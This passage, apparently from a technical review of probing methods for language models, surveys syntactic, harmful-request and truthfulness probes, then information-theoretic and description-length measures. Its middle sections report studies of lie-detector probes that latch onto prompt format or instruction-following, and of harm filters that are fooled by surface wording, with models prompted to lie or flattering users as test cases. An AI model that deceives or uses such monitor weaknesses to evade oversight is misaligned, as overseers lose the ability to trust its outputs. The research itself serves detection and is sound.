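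The formula also uses the wrong number of possible probes. Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes on vectors of D numbers, but D + 1 weights that can each take 2³² values allow (2³²)^(D+1) combinations. For 65,536 examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the correct count raises the bound from 0.039 to more than 1, which guarantees nothing about accuracy. The direct test does not depend on the formula and is the more useful part of their method. It shows that the amount of data needed varies with the size of the gap. For example, 1,024 training sentences were enough to distinguish BERT from a deliberately damaged copy when the gap was about 13 points.

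All of this concerns reliability, meaning whether repeating the experiment would give the same result. Zhu and colleagues distinguish it from validity, meaning whether the experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. If the dataset has a confound, a larger sample from the same source only makes the misleading result more reliable.

### Testing syntactic probes on nonsense words

One way to test a probe's validity is to break the correlation. Grammar and meaning are usually correlated in real text. In "the dog chased two cats", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" without using any grammatical information, because dogs often chase things. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed most of these semantic clues by replacing words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

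"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" added regular English endings to pseudowords, strings that look like English words but mean nothing, to make 1,361 distinct words. It then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an annotated test set of about 1,400 sentences with pseudowords of the same grammatical form wherever one was available. The sentences kept their grammatical structure, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

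They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. Both probes predict how many steps apart two words are in the sentence's dependency tree. "Dog" and "cats" are two steps apart, since both attach to "chased". They trained the structural probe to match the true distances and scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They trained the perceptron probe to predict distances that produce the right tree and scored it by the percentage of links it identified correctly.

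Both probes did worse on the nonsense sentences with all three models. The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 points, but it still beat the baselines, and on BERT it stayed 20.4 points ahead of a probe on static word vectors with position information added. The structural probe held up less well against a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2's score dropped to 0.580, below even the 0.584 of the baseline that links each word to the next.

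Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, so the probes' results on ordinary text should not count as evidence about syntax. They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A probe trained on nonsense sentences might have found more, but they had too few pseudowords to train one. The drop may also occur because the models represent a sentence less well when it is full of strings they have never seen. The 20.4-point lead that remains on BERT is some evidence that its vectors hold structural information that does not depend on familiar words.

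The strong baselines are another reason for caution. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of these are much more common than others. With directions and labels, there are just over a billion. It is therefore easier for a probe to do well without any syntax when the task leaves out directions and labels.

### Harmful requests and surface features

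Researchers have also proposed probes as safety filters that detect harmful requests from a language model's representations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on the last-layer vector of a request's final token. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on held-out requests from the same sources and on three new datasets. The table shows the probes' accuracy for three of the seven models, with BeaverTailsEval as the source of harmful requests.

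| Model | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

All the HarmBench requests are harmful, so the Gemma probe's 29.5% accuracy there is the share of harmful requests it catches. It also wrongly flags 15.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, so it does only slightly better than flagging requests at random. These figures depend on a fixed cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless". A different cut-off might catch more harmful requests but also raise more false alarms, and accuracy alone does not show how good that trade-off would be.

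Wang and colleagues compared the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that doesn't use the model's representations. It counts how often each word or sequence of two or three words occurs in harmful and harmless training examples, and combines these frequencies as if they were independent. Its accuracy on requests from the same sources ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording alone, and a probe's 99.6% accuracy is no evidence that it detects harm. This doesn't prove that the probe uses the same word sequences, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. They also didn't test Naive Bayes on the new datasets, so we don't know whether it would transfer worse than the probes.

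Editing the requests gives better evidence about what the probes use. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". When the harmful requests came from AdvBench, the Gemma probe correctly labelled only 24.4% of the edited versions as harmless. That figure rose to 82.7% after GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, so the probe was evidently responding to phrasing. The test is harsh because many of the edited requests are probably near copies of harmful requests in the training data. Individual words mattered too, since the probes wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

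The information that the probes missed was available to the models. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4b-it whether requests were harmful, it classified 98.5% of HarmBench and 100% of Dolly correctly. So a probe's failure on new data does not show that the model cannot recognise the property. The training data allowed an easier solution, and the probe learned it. Logistic regression and a small MLP also did badly on the edited requests, so changing the probe did not help.

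### Do truthfulness probes transfer?

Many researchers hope to use probes to detect when a language model gives a false answer to a question it could have answered correctly. They usually train a truthfulness probe on true and false statements about a few topics, such as the locations of cities. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that almost always gets the order backwards scores near zero.

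Early probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". They may have learned typical associations between words, which stay the same when negation reverses a statement's truth. The problem is smaller in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transferred to negated statements on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier findings that probes transfer better after training on more than 40 datasets, but that transfer to harder question-answering datasets is weaker.

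Researchers disagree about what poor transfer means. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes trained on different tasks have little in common, and concluded that models have several incompatible representations of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this doesn't follow, because a general truth direction may exist even if a probe trained on one kind of truth fails to find it.

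Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true within a work of fiction, and ethically right. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, and the probes also transferred to several earlier tests of honesty, though not equally to all. These are among the more favourable results in this literature. But the probes scored barely above chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two new datasets. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

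A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so one direction can fit every dataset. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so this result does not show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie. The probe also cannot be tracking literal truth alone. In the dataset with the prompt to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count true statements as the lies, because the user expects false ones. To score well everywhere, the probe must rank true statements above false ones in most datasets and below them in this one.

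They could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, they compute

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the representations in the test data. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which leaves out Σ. The result is less mysterious than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain does very well there, so another probe with similar scores will too. It does mean that a low cosine similarity is weak evidence for separate representations of truth, because the probes may differ mostly in directions along which the representations hardly vary.

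### When the new data share the old confound

A probe's success on new data is weak evidence that it found the intended property if the same confound is present there. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on others, such as science. Every prompt for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe could have succeeded on a new subject by detecting the prompt format alone.

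Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a test that separates the two. Three language models answered about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if it fits the role. This is nearly the opposite of how Ying and colleagues label statements when a model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, which shows why it is important to define the property in advance.

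In the first version of the test, the system prompt that sets the model's role is enough to predict the label. The second version uses the same role-playing prompt for both answers, so only the answers differ. A separate test separates truth from obedience to instructions. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

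| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
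| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All of these probes look usable on the first version of the test, but two of them fall below chance when the prompt is the same for both answers. Their training data came from models instructed to be honest or dishonest, so they could learn to recognise the instruction. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt could not tell them apart that way, and its score hardly changes.

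The last column shows a different confound. In ordinary training data, a true answer is usually also an obedient one, and when the two conflict, all five earlier probes score the obedient answer higher. The probe in the fifth row has the lowest score in this column, even though it had by far the most training data (129,776 responses).

To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues included questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, and trained the new probe to label both possible answers as true or false. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because they designed the training data around that confound. Its results on role-play are more informative because the training data contained no such roles. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9 across all three models and both versions of the test. They still expect other confounds to turn up. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you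 lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-playing prompt.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also found that changing the training data helps. Deception probes that failed when the writing style changed reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles once their training data included a variety of styles. This held for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. A new kind of lie is a harder test than a new style. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail when the kind of lie changes, especially if nobody could spot the lie from the transcript alone.

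### Detecting a property and explaining a model

How much a confound matters depends on what the probe is for. A detector has to predict reliably on the inputs it will receive in use. If harmful requests always contained certain words, a probe that recognised those words would be a good filter even if the model had no concept of harm. The relevant tests are how well the probe predicts on new data that resemble actual use, how often it raises false alarms, and how it compares with simpler methods. If Naive Bayes does equally well on those data, there is little reason to use a probe.

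Even a reliable detector may need retraining when the model changes. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat versions of the same models. They used probes for four kinds of truth to detect answers that the model had changed to please the user. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

If the goal is to explain the model, finding a correlated feature is a mistake even if that feature predicts every label. Even when a probe finds the right feature, the model may not use it. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-8B by adding truth directions to its internal computation while it answered factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. The general direction, which had separated true from false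 in every domain, slightly reduced that preference. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, useful for monitoring but with no causal role of its own. However, the questions were all factual, so the test favoured directions learned from factual data.

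## Does a probe measure how much information a representation holds?

When a probe predicts a property well and the dataset has no obvious confounds, it is natural to say that the representation holds a lot of information about the property. Pimentel and colleagues took this literally and proposed that a probing experiment estimates the mutual information I(Z; R) between the property Z and the representation R. This definition is precise, but it implies that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, whatever BERT has learned. Other researchers still used information theory, but measured how much information a limited probe can extract.

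### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Nobody can compute I(Z; R) directly, because the true probabilities of the labels are unknown, but a probe's loss on held-out data sets a lower limit on it. The probe's cross-entropy exceeds the remaining entropy H(Z | R) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Substituting this into I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) gives

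I(Z; R) = H(Z) − cross-entropy + average KL divergence.

KL divergence is never negative, so

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound falls short by exactly the probe's KL divergence. H(Z) and I(Z; R) are the same for all probes on one representation, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, whether it is linear or has five hidden layers.

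A probe with a lower loss on held-out data gives a better estimate. Pimentel and colleagues put this as "bigger probes are better", but a large probe that has overfitted will have a high held-out loss and give a worse estimate than a small one. For each of their estimates, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

### Why BERT's vectors hold as much information as the sentence

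BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality, the vectors can't have more mutual information with a word's label than the sentence has.

To show that they have no less, Pimentel and colleagues assume that every vector is unique, so that no two tokens ever get the same one, whether they are in the same sentence or in different sentences. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors, for example by running BERT on every possible sentence until the vectors match. Call this reverse function BERT⁻¹. It is also a form of processing, so it cannot add information either:

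I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z; S).

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The same reasoning applies to a single token's vector, because the assumption implies that this vector alone determines the sentence and the token's position in it.

This argument doesn't depend on what BERT learned. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a representation that assigns each sentence a different whole number. That number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does, though it is less useful. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because we know the answer before running the experiment. A perfect probe would only measure a property of English, namely how well its sentences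 determine parts of speech.

They defend the uniqueness assumption by arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so an exact coincidence is practically impossible. They ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave stronger support for the assumption in decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. They proved that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model they tested. Exceptions are possible, for instance if someone deliberately gives two vocabulary items the same input vector. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only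 model, but the assumption looks reasonable there too.

The theorem also holds for networks with random starting weights, which is a problem for using mutual information to find out what a network has learned. An untrained network's vectors also determine the prompt, so they have the same mutual information with parts of speech as the trained network's vectors. With perfect probes, the random-model baseline would always equal the trained model's result.

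Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt. At each position, it runs the model on the text recovered so far plus a candidate token, and accepts the candidate if the resulting vector matches the observed one. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But the algorithm needs the model's weights and the vectors at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes the existence of a single correct answer from the difficulty of computing it efficiently. A probe doesn't have the model's weights and can't search through candidate sentences, so a vector can contain a property that the probe cannot extract.

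### Control functions and the gain

A comparison can still show how much the context of a word adds to the word itself. Pimentel and colleagues use their control functions for this. Their function c identifies the word that a vector stands for and replaces the vector with a static one for that word. The gain is the mutual information that this step destroys:

G = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)).

The gain cannot be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. It equals I(Z; R | c(R)), the information about Z that R adds once c(R) is known. The estimate of the gain is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on the static vectors minus that of a probe trained on BERT's vectors. Each cross-entropy includes its own KL divergence, so the estimate can be too high, too low or even negative.

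They ran this on the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. One control used fastText, a set of static vectors that reflect a word's spelling and its typical neighbours. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the label remain when a probe is given each kind of vector. The percentages are the gain as a share of the label's entropy.

| Language | Part of speech, fastText | Part of speech, BERT | Gain | Dependency label, fastText | Dependency label, BERT | Gain |
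|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

For parts of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. For dependency labels, it improved in all eleven, most in English, by 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is an uninformative probing task because most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech. They also conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

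The 12% is a share of the total uncertainty about English dependency labels, which is 4.48 bits. The word alone, as represented by fastText, removes all but 1.00 bit of that, and BERT removes more than half of what remains. So context matters a good deal in cases where the word alone doesn't settle the label.

The negative gains are a bigger problem because they should be impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to finite training data, which leaves a larger KL divergence for BERT's vectors than for fastText's. In Turkish, the label's entropy is 3.03 bits, so the probe on BERT's vectors gives a lower bound of 3.03 − 0.36 = 2.67 bits on the information they hold. The probe on fastText's vectors gives a lower bound of 2.80 bits. If BERT's vectors are unique, they hold at least as much information as fastText's, so the better lower bound for BERT's Turkish vectors comes from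 the fastText probe.

A second control, using one-hot vectors, shows the same thing. These vectors have a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else, so they give only the word's identity. They should have the same mutual information with the label as fastText vectors, provided no two words share a fastText vector. In Finnish, however, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.80 bits with one-hot vectors and 0.19 bits with fastText vectors. The estimates evidently depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from the vectors.

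Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should define ease of extraction. They point out that it can't be defined by counting a probe's layers, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is large enough.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Hewitt and colleagues instead conclude from the data-processing argument that estimating mutual information "is not the goal of probing". They base their alternative on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which starts with the example of encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message encrypted with a known public key, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text. But any realistic classifier can predict the topic far more easily from the plain text.

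Xu and colleagues make the limits of the classifier part of the definition. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of Z given R is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Z | R) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log f(z | r)].

Here f(z | r) is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label, and E is the average over all examples. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best value may only be approached.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no information about R. V-information, also called usable information, is the difference:

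I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R).

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. A linear probe ignores its input when its weights are zero. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The arrow in the notation shows direction, which matters because a text is easy to encrypt but hard to recover from its encrypted version.

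A simple cipher shows how processing can increase V-information. Let Z be +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, with both equally common. A representation consists of two numbers, a random key K that is +1 or −1, and the encrypted label C = Z × K. Multiplying the two recovers the label, because C × K = Z, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But nouns have the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while verbs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no weighted sum separates these. The best linear probe therefore gives both labels a probability of 50% for every input. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as without the representation, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. If the representation is replaced by the product C × K, a linear probe can predict the label, and the V-information rises to 1 bit.

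Now suppose the next layer computes the product C × K. A linear probe can predict the label from this single number, so the V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, so it can describe what later layers contribute. This pattern fits the results of Alain and Bengio, whose linear probes did better at each successive stage of an image network.

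V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitable families, the error of an estimate from N examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Estimates of mutual information for long vectors have no such guarantee. To measure V-information, researchers run an ordinary probing experiment and report the cross-entropy instead of the accuracy. If a linear probe fails to use a complicated pattern, an estimate of mutual information will be wrong, and a larger probe would correct it. V-information for linear probes is meant to exclude such patterns, so the same failure is not an error.

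Researchers still use the measure with language models. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it together with a pointwise version, which scores a single example by how much less surprising the label is to the model given the input. The pointwise score is negative when the model would have predicted the label better by ignoring the input. According to the paper, the average score over part of a dataset is not strictly the V-information of that part, because the model was fitted to a different distribution.

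### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline can hide what a representation contributes. For example, a representation might encode part of speech in context only for ambiguous words, such as "love". Static vectors would easily outscore it because most words aren't ambiguous, so the comparison would suggest that it encodes less grammatical information than they do.

Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the representation R, and the other receives B joined to zeros. The difference in cross-entropy estimates the conditional V-information I_V(R → Z | B), the usable information about Z that R adds to B. If the probes had unlimited power, this would equal the ordinary difference between probing the representation and probing the baseline, since a unique contextual vector already determines the word. The two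 quantities may differ for linear probes because the word's identity can become harder to read in deeper layers.

Probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang left open whether this is only because the word is easier to identify in the first layer. To address this question, Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline and linear probes as the probe family. The figures are in bits of V-information.

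| Property | Layer 1, baseline subtracted | Layer 2, baseline subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The first layer still leads, but for coarse parts of speech its lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of its apparent advantage came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors, conditional probing shows that part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors lasts much deeper into the network than subtracting the baseline suggests. Subtraction makes part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers. The differences between layers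 also shrink for dependency labels, but the results for named entities and sentiment stay the same.

Differences of 0.01 bits in the table are too small to interpret, including the lead that remains for fine parts of speech. In theory, the conditional figure is never below the subtracted one, because a probe that receives the baseline can always leave it unused. But for sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 and the subtracted one is 0.18.

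### Varying the probe or the amount of data

V-information requires choosing a single family of probes, and that choice can decide the result. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal alone. Choosing the most accurate probe leads back to mutual information, which depends only on the sentence. Choosing the simplest probe makes one-hot vectors look best, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which is exactly what one-hot vectors provide.

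They therefore train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. They summarise the frontier by the area under it, called the hypervolume. For linear probes, they measure complexity by properties of the weight matrix, such as its rank. For MLPs, they measure it by how well the probe fits training data whose labels have been shuffled among all the tokens. Control tasks, by contrast, keep one label per word and use accuracy on test data.

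With one of the measures for linear probes, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. *Pareto Probing* blames the task. A lookup table alone tags 86% of English words correctly and finds 68% of dependency labels when the probe is told which two words are linked. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the parent of every word, the expected differences appear:

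| Language | Hypervolume, random vector for each word | Hypervolume, fastText | Hypervolume, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT has the largest hypervolume in every language except Marathi, whose training set contains only about 3,000 words. In English, fastText barely improves on random vectors, so BERT's lead comes almost entirely from context. Pimentel and colleagues had earlier found small gains, partly because they used tasks that a probe could mostly solve from the word alone.

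Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the training data instead of the probe. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is how much a representation reduces cross-entropy when predictors with and without it have learned from the same N labelled examples. It is zero when N is zero. With unlimited data, it approaches the mutual information if the probe's family contains the true distribution, and the family's V-information otherwise. The faster it rises with N, the easier the property is to extract.

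Unlike mutual information, this quantity can be negative. With few examples of English dependency labels, probes predicted worse from BERT and similar models than with no representation at all, because they overfit such long vectors, while fastText still improved predictions. With more data, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText on English parts of speech, as expected if both identify the word and differ only in how easily a probe can learn from them. These learning curves separated the representations even on parts of speech, which had looked too easy to be worth probing when every probe had plenty of labels.

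### What choosing a probe family commits one to

Mutual information measures whether a property is present in a representation. We already know the answer for contextual vectors that determine the whole sentence, but not for representations that discard part of their input, such as a static word vector or an average over a sentence.

V-information depends on both the representation and the family of probes, so changing the family can reverse a ranking of representations. A linear probe gets no information from the encrypted pair above, but it gets 0.278 bits from a single number that indicates the right label 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of high and low values. The noisy number therefore ranks higher under linear probes, while the encrypted pair ranks higher under MLPs, which can extract the full bit from it. Both rankings are correct, but a claim that one representation "contains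 more" about the property is incomplete unless it specifies the probe family.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, to be chosen independently of the probing results. A linear family assumes that some weighted sum of the vector's numbers tracks the property. Pimentel and Cotterell call such restrictions arbitrary, and *Pareto Probing* cites the objection that training rarely aims to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it. These are good objections to using a linear probe to measure everything the representation holds. They matter less if the question is whether the information has a linear form, because a low score then suggests that it doesn't.

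Pareto curves and learning curves make the result less dependent on one cut-off, but both still depend on the researcher's choices. Pareto curves need a measure of complexity, and *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that different measures lead to different findings. Learning curves depend on the probe's design and on what it assumes before seeing any data. If the question is what the network itself can extract, the relevant predictor is the rest of the network, with its existing weights.

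## How does description length measure how easily a property can be read out?

Two representations can give the same probing accuracy even if the probe needs 500 labelled examples for one and 50,000 for the other. V-information does not show this difference because it describes the best probe in a family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed using codelength to reflect both the probe's final quality and the effort needed to reach it. Codelength is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, which holds that the best model of some data gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

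### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice has n vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she ignores the vectors, each label takes log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code, and its total length is n log₂ K bits.

A probe lets her do better, because a good code uses short strings for likely labels and long strings for unlikely ones. With an ideal code, a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 1/16 costs four. For all n labels, the cost is

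data cost = −Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th vector and zᵢ its label. This is n times the probe's average cross-entropy, so a probe that predicts the labels better also compresses them better. The mutual information between vectors and labels limits how far this can go.

Bob can decode the message only if he has the same probe as Alice. If the probe had memorised every label, Alice would need no extra bits to encode the labels, but she would have to send them as part of the probe. The codelength therefore has to account for the probe as well as the labels, and Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways.

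### The variational code: paying for the weights

The obvious method, sending the probe's weights and then the labels, takes far more bits than sending the labels with a uniform code. The main probe in these experiments has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each, while the uniform code for all the labels takes 5.2 million.

Most weights don't need that much precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, the approximate posterior, which favours weights that predict the labels well. The total cost is

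variational codelength = D(β ‖ α) + expected data cost,

where the expected data cost is an average over weights drawn from β.

The KL divergence D(β ‖ α) is the number of bits needed to send the probe. Suppose the prior for one weight is uniform between −8 and 8, and the posterior is uniform over a narrower interval within that range. If this interval has a width of 1, the weight needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If its width is 1/64, the weight needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A weight that can take any value in the original range needs no bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. The bits-back argument provides the formal justification. Alice can use her freedom to choose among acceptable weights to send Bob another message, so she doesn't have to count those bits.

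Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Researchers can then inspect the size of the remaining probe.

### The online code: paying while the probe learns

In the online, or prequential, code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both now have the same labelled examples, so each can train an identical probe, which Alice uses to encode the second block. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far, use it for the third block, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

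For example, take 1,000 labels from four classes, with blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The uniform code uses log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label, so the first block always takes 200 bits. The table compares two representations, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 100 × 1.8 = 180 |
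| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 200 × 1.2 = 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 |
| Total | | 520 bits | 740 bits |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits. Both probes end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label, so they tie on final quality. The code for B is 220 bits longer because the probe learned more slowly from B.

The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov estimate one by subtracting the number of bits that a probe trained on all the labels needs to encode them. If that probe also averages 0.2 bits per label, the labels take 200 bits, which leaves 320 bits for A and 540 for B. They recommend the online code for convenience, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. The variational code is their recommendation for seeing how large a probe the task requires.

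### Real tags and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, which has 950,028 training labels. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes in Hewitt and Liang's study. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits), and "control" is the task that gives each word type a fixed random tag.

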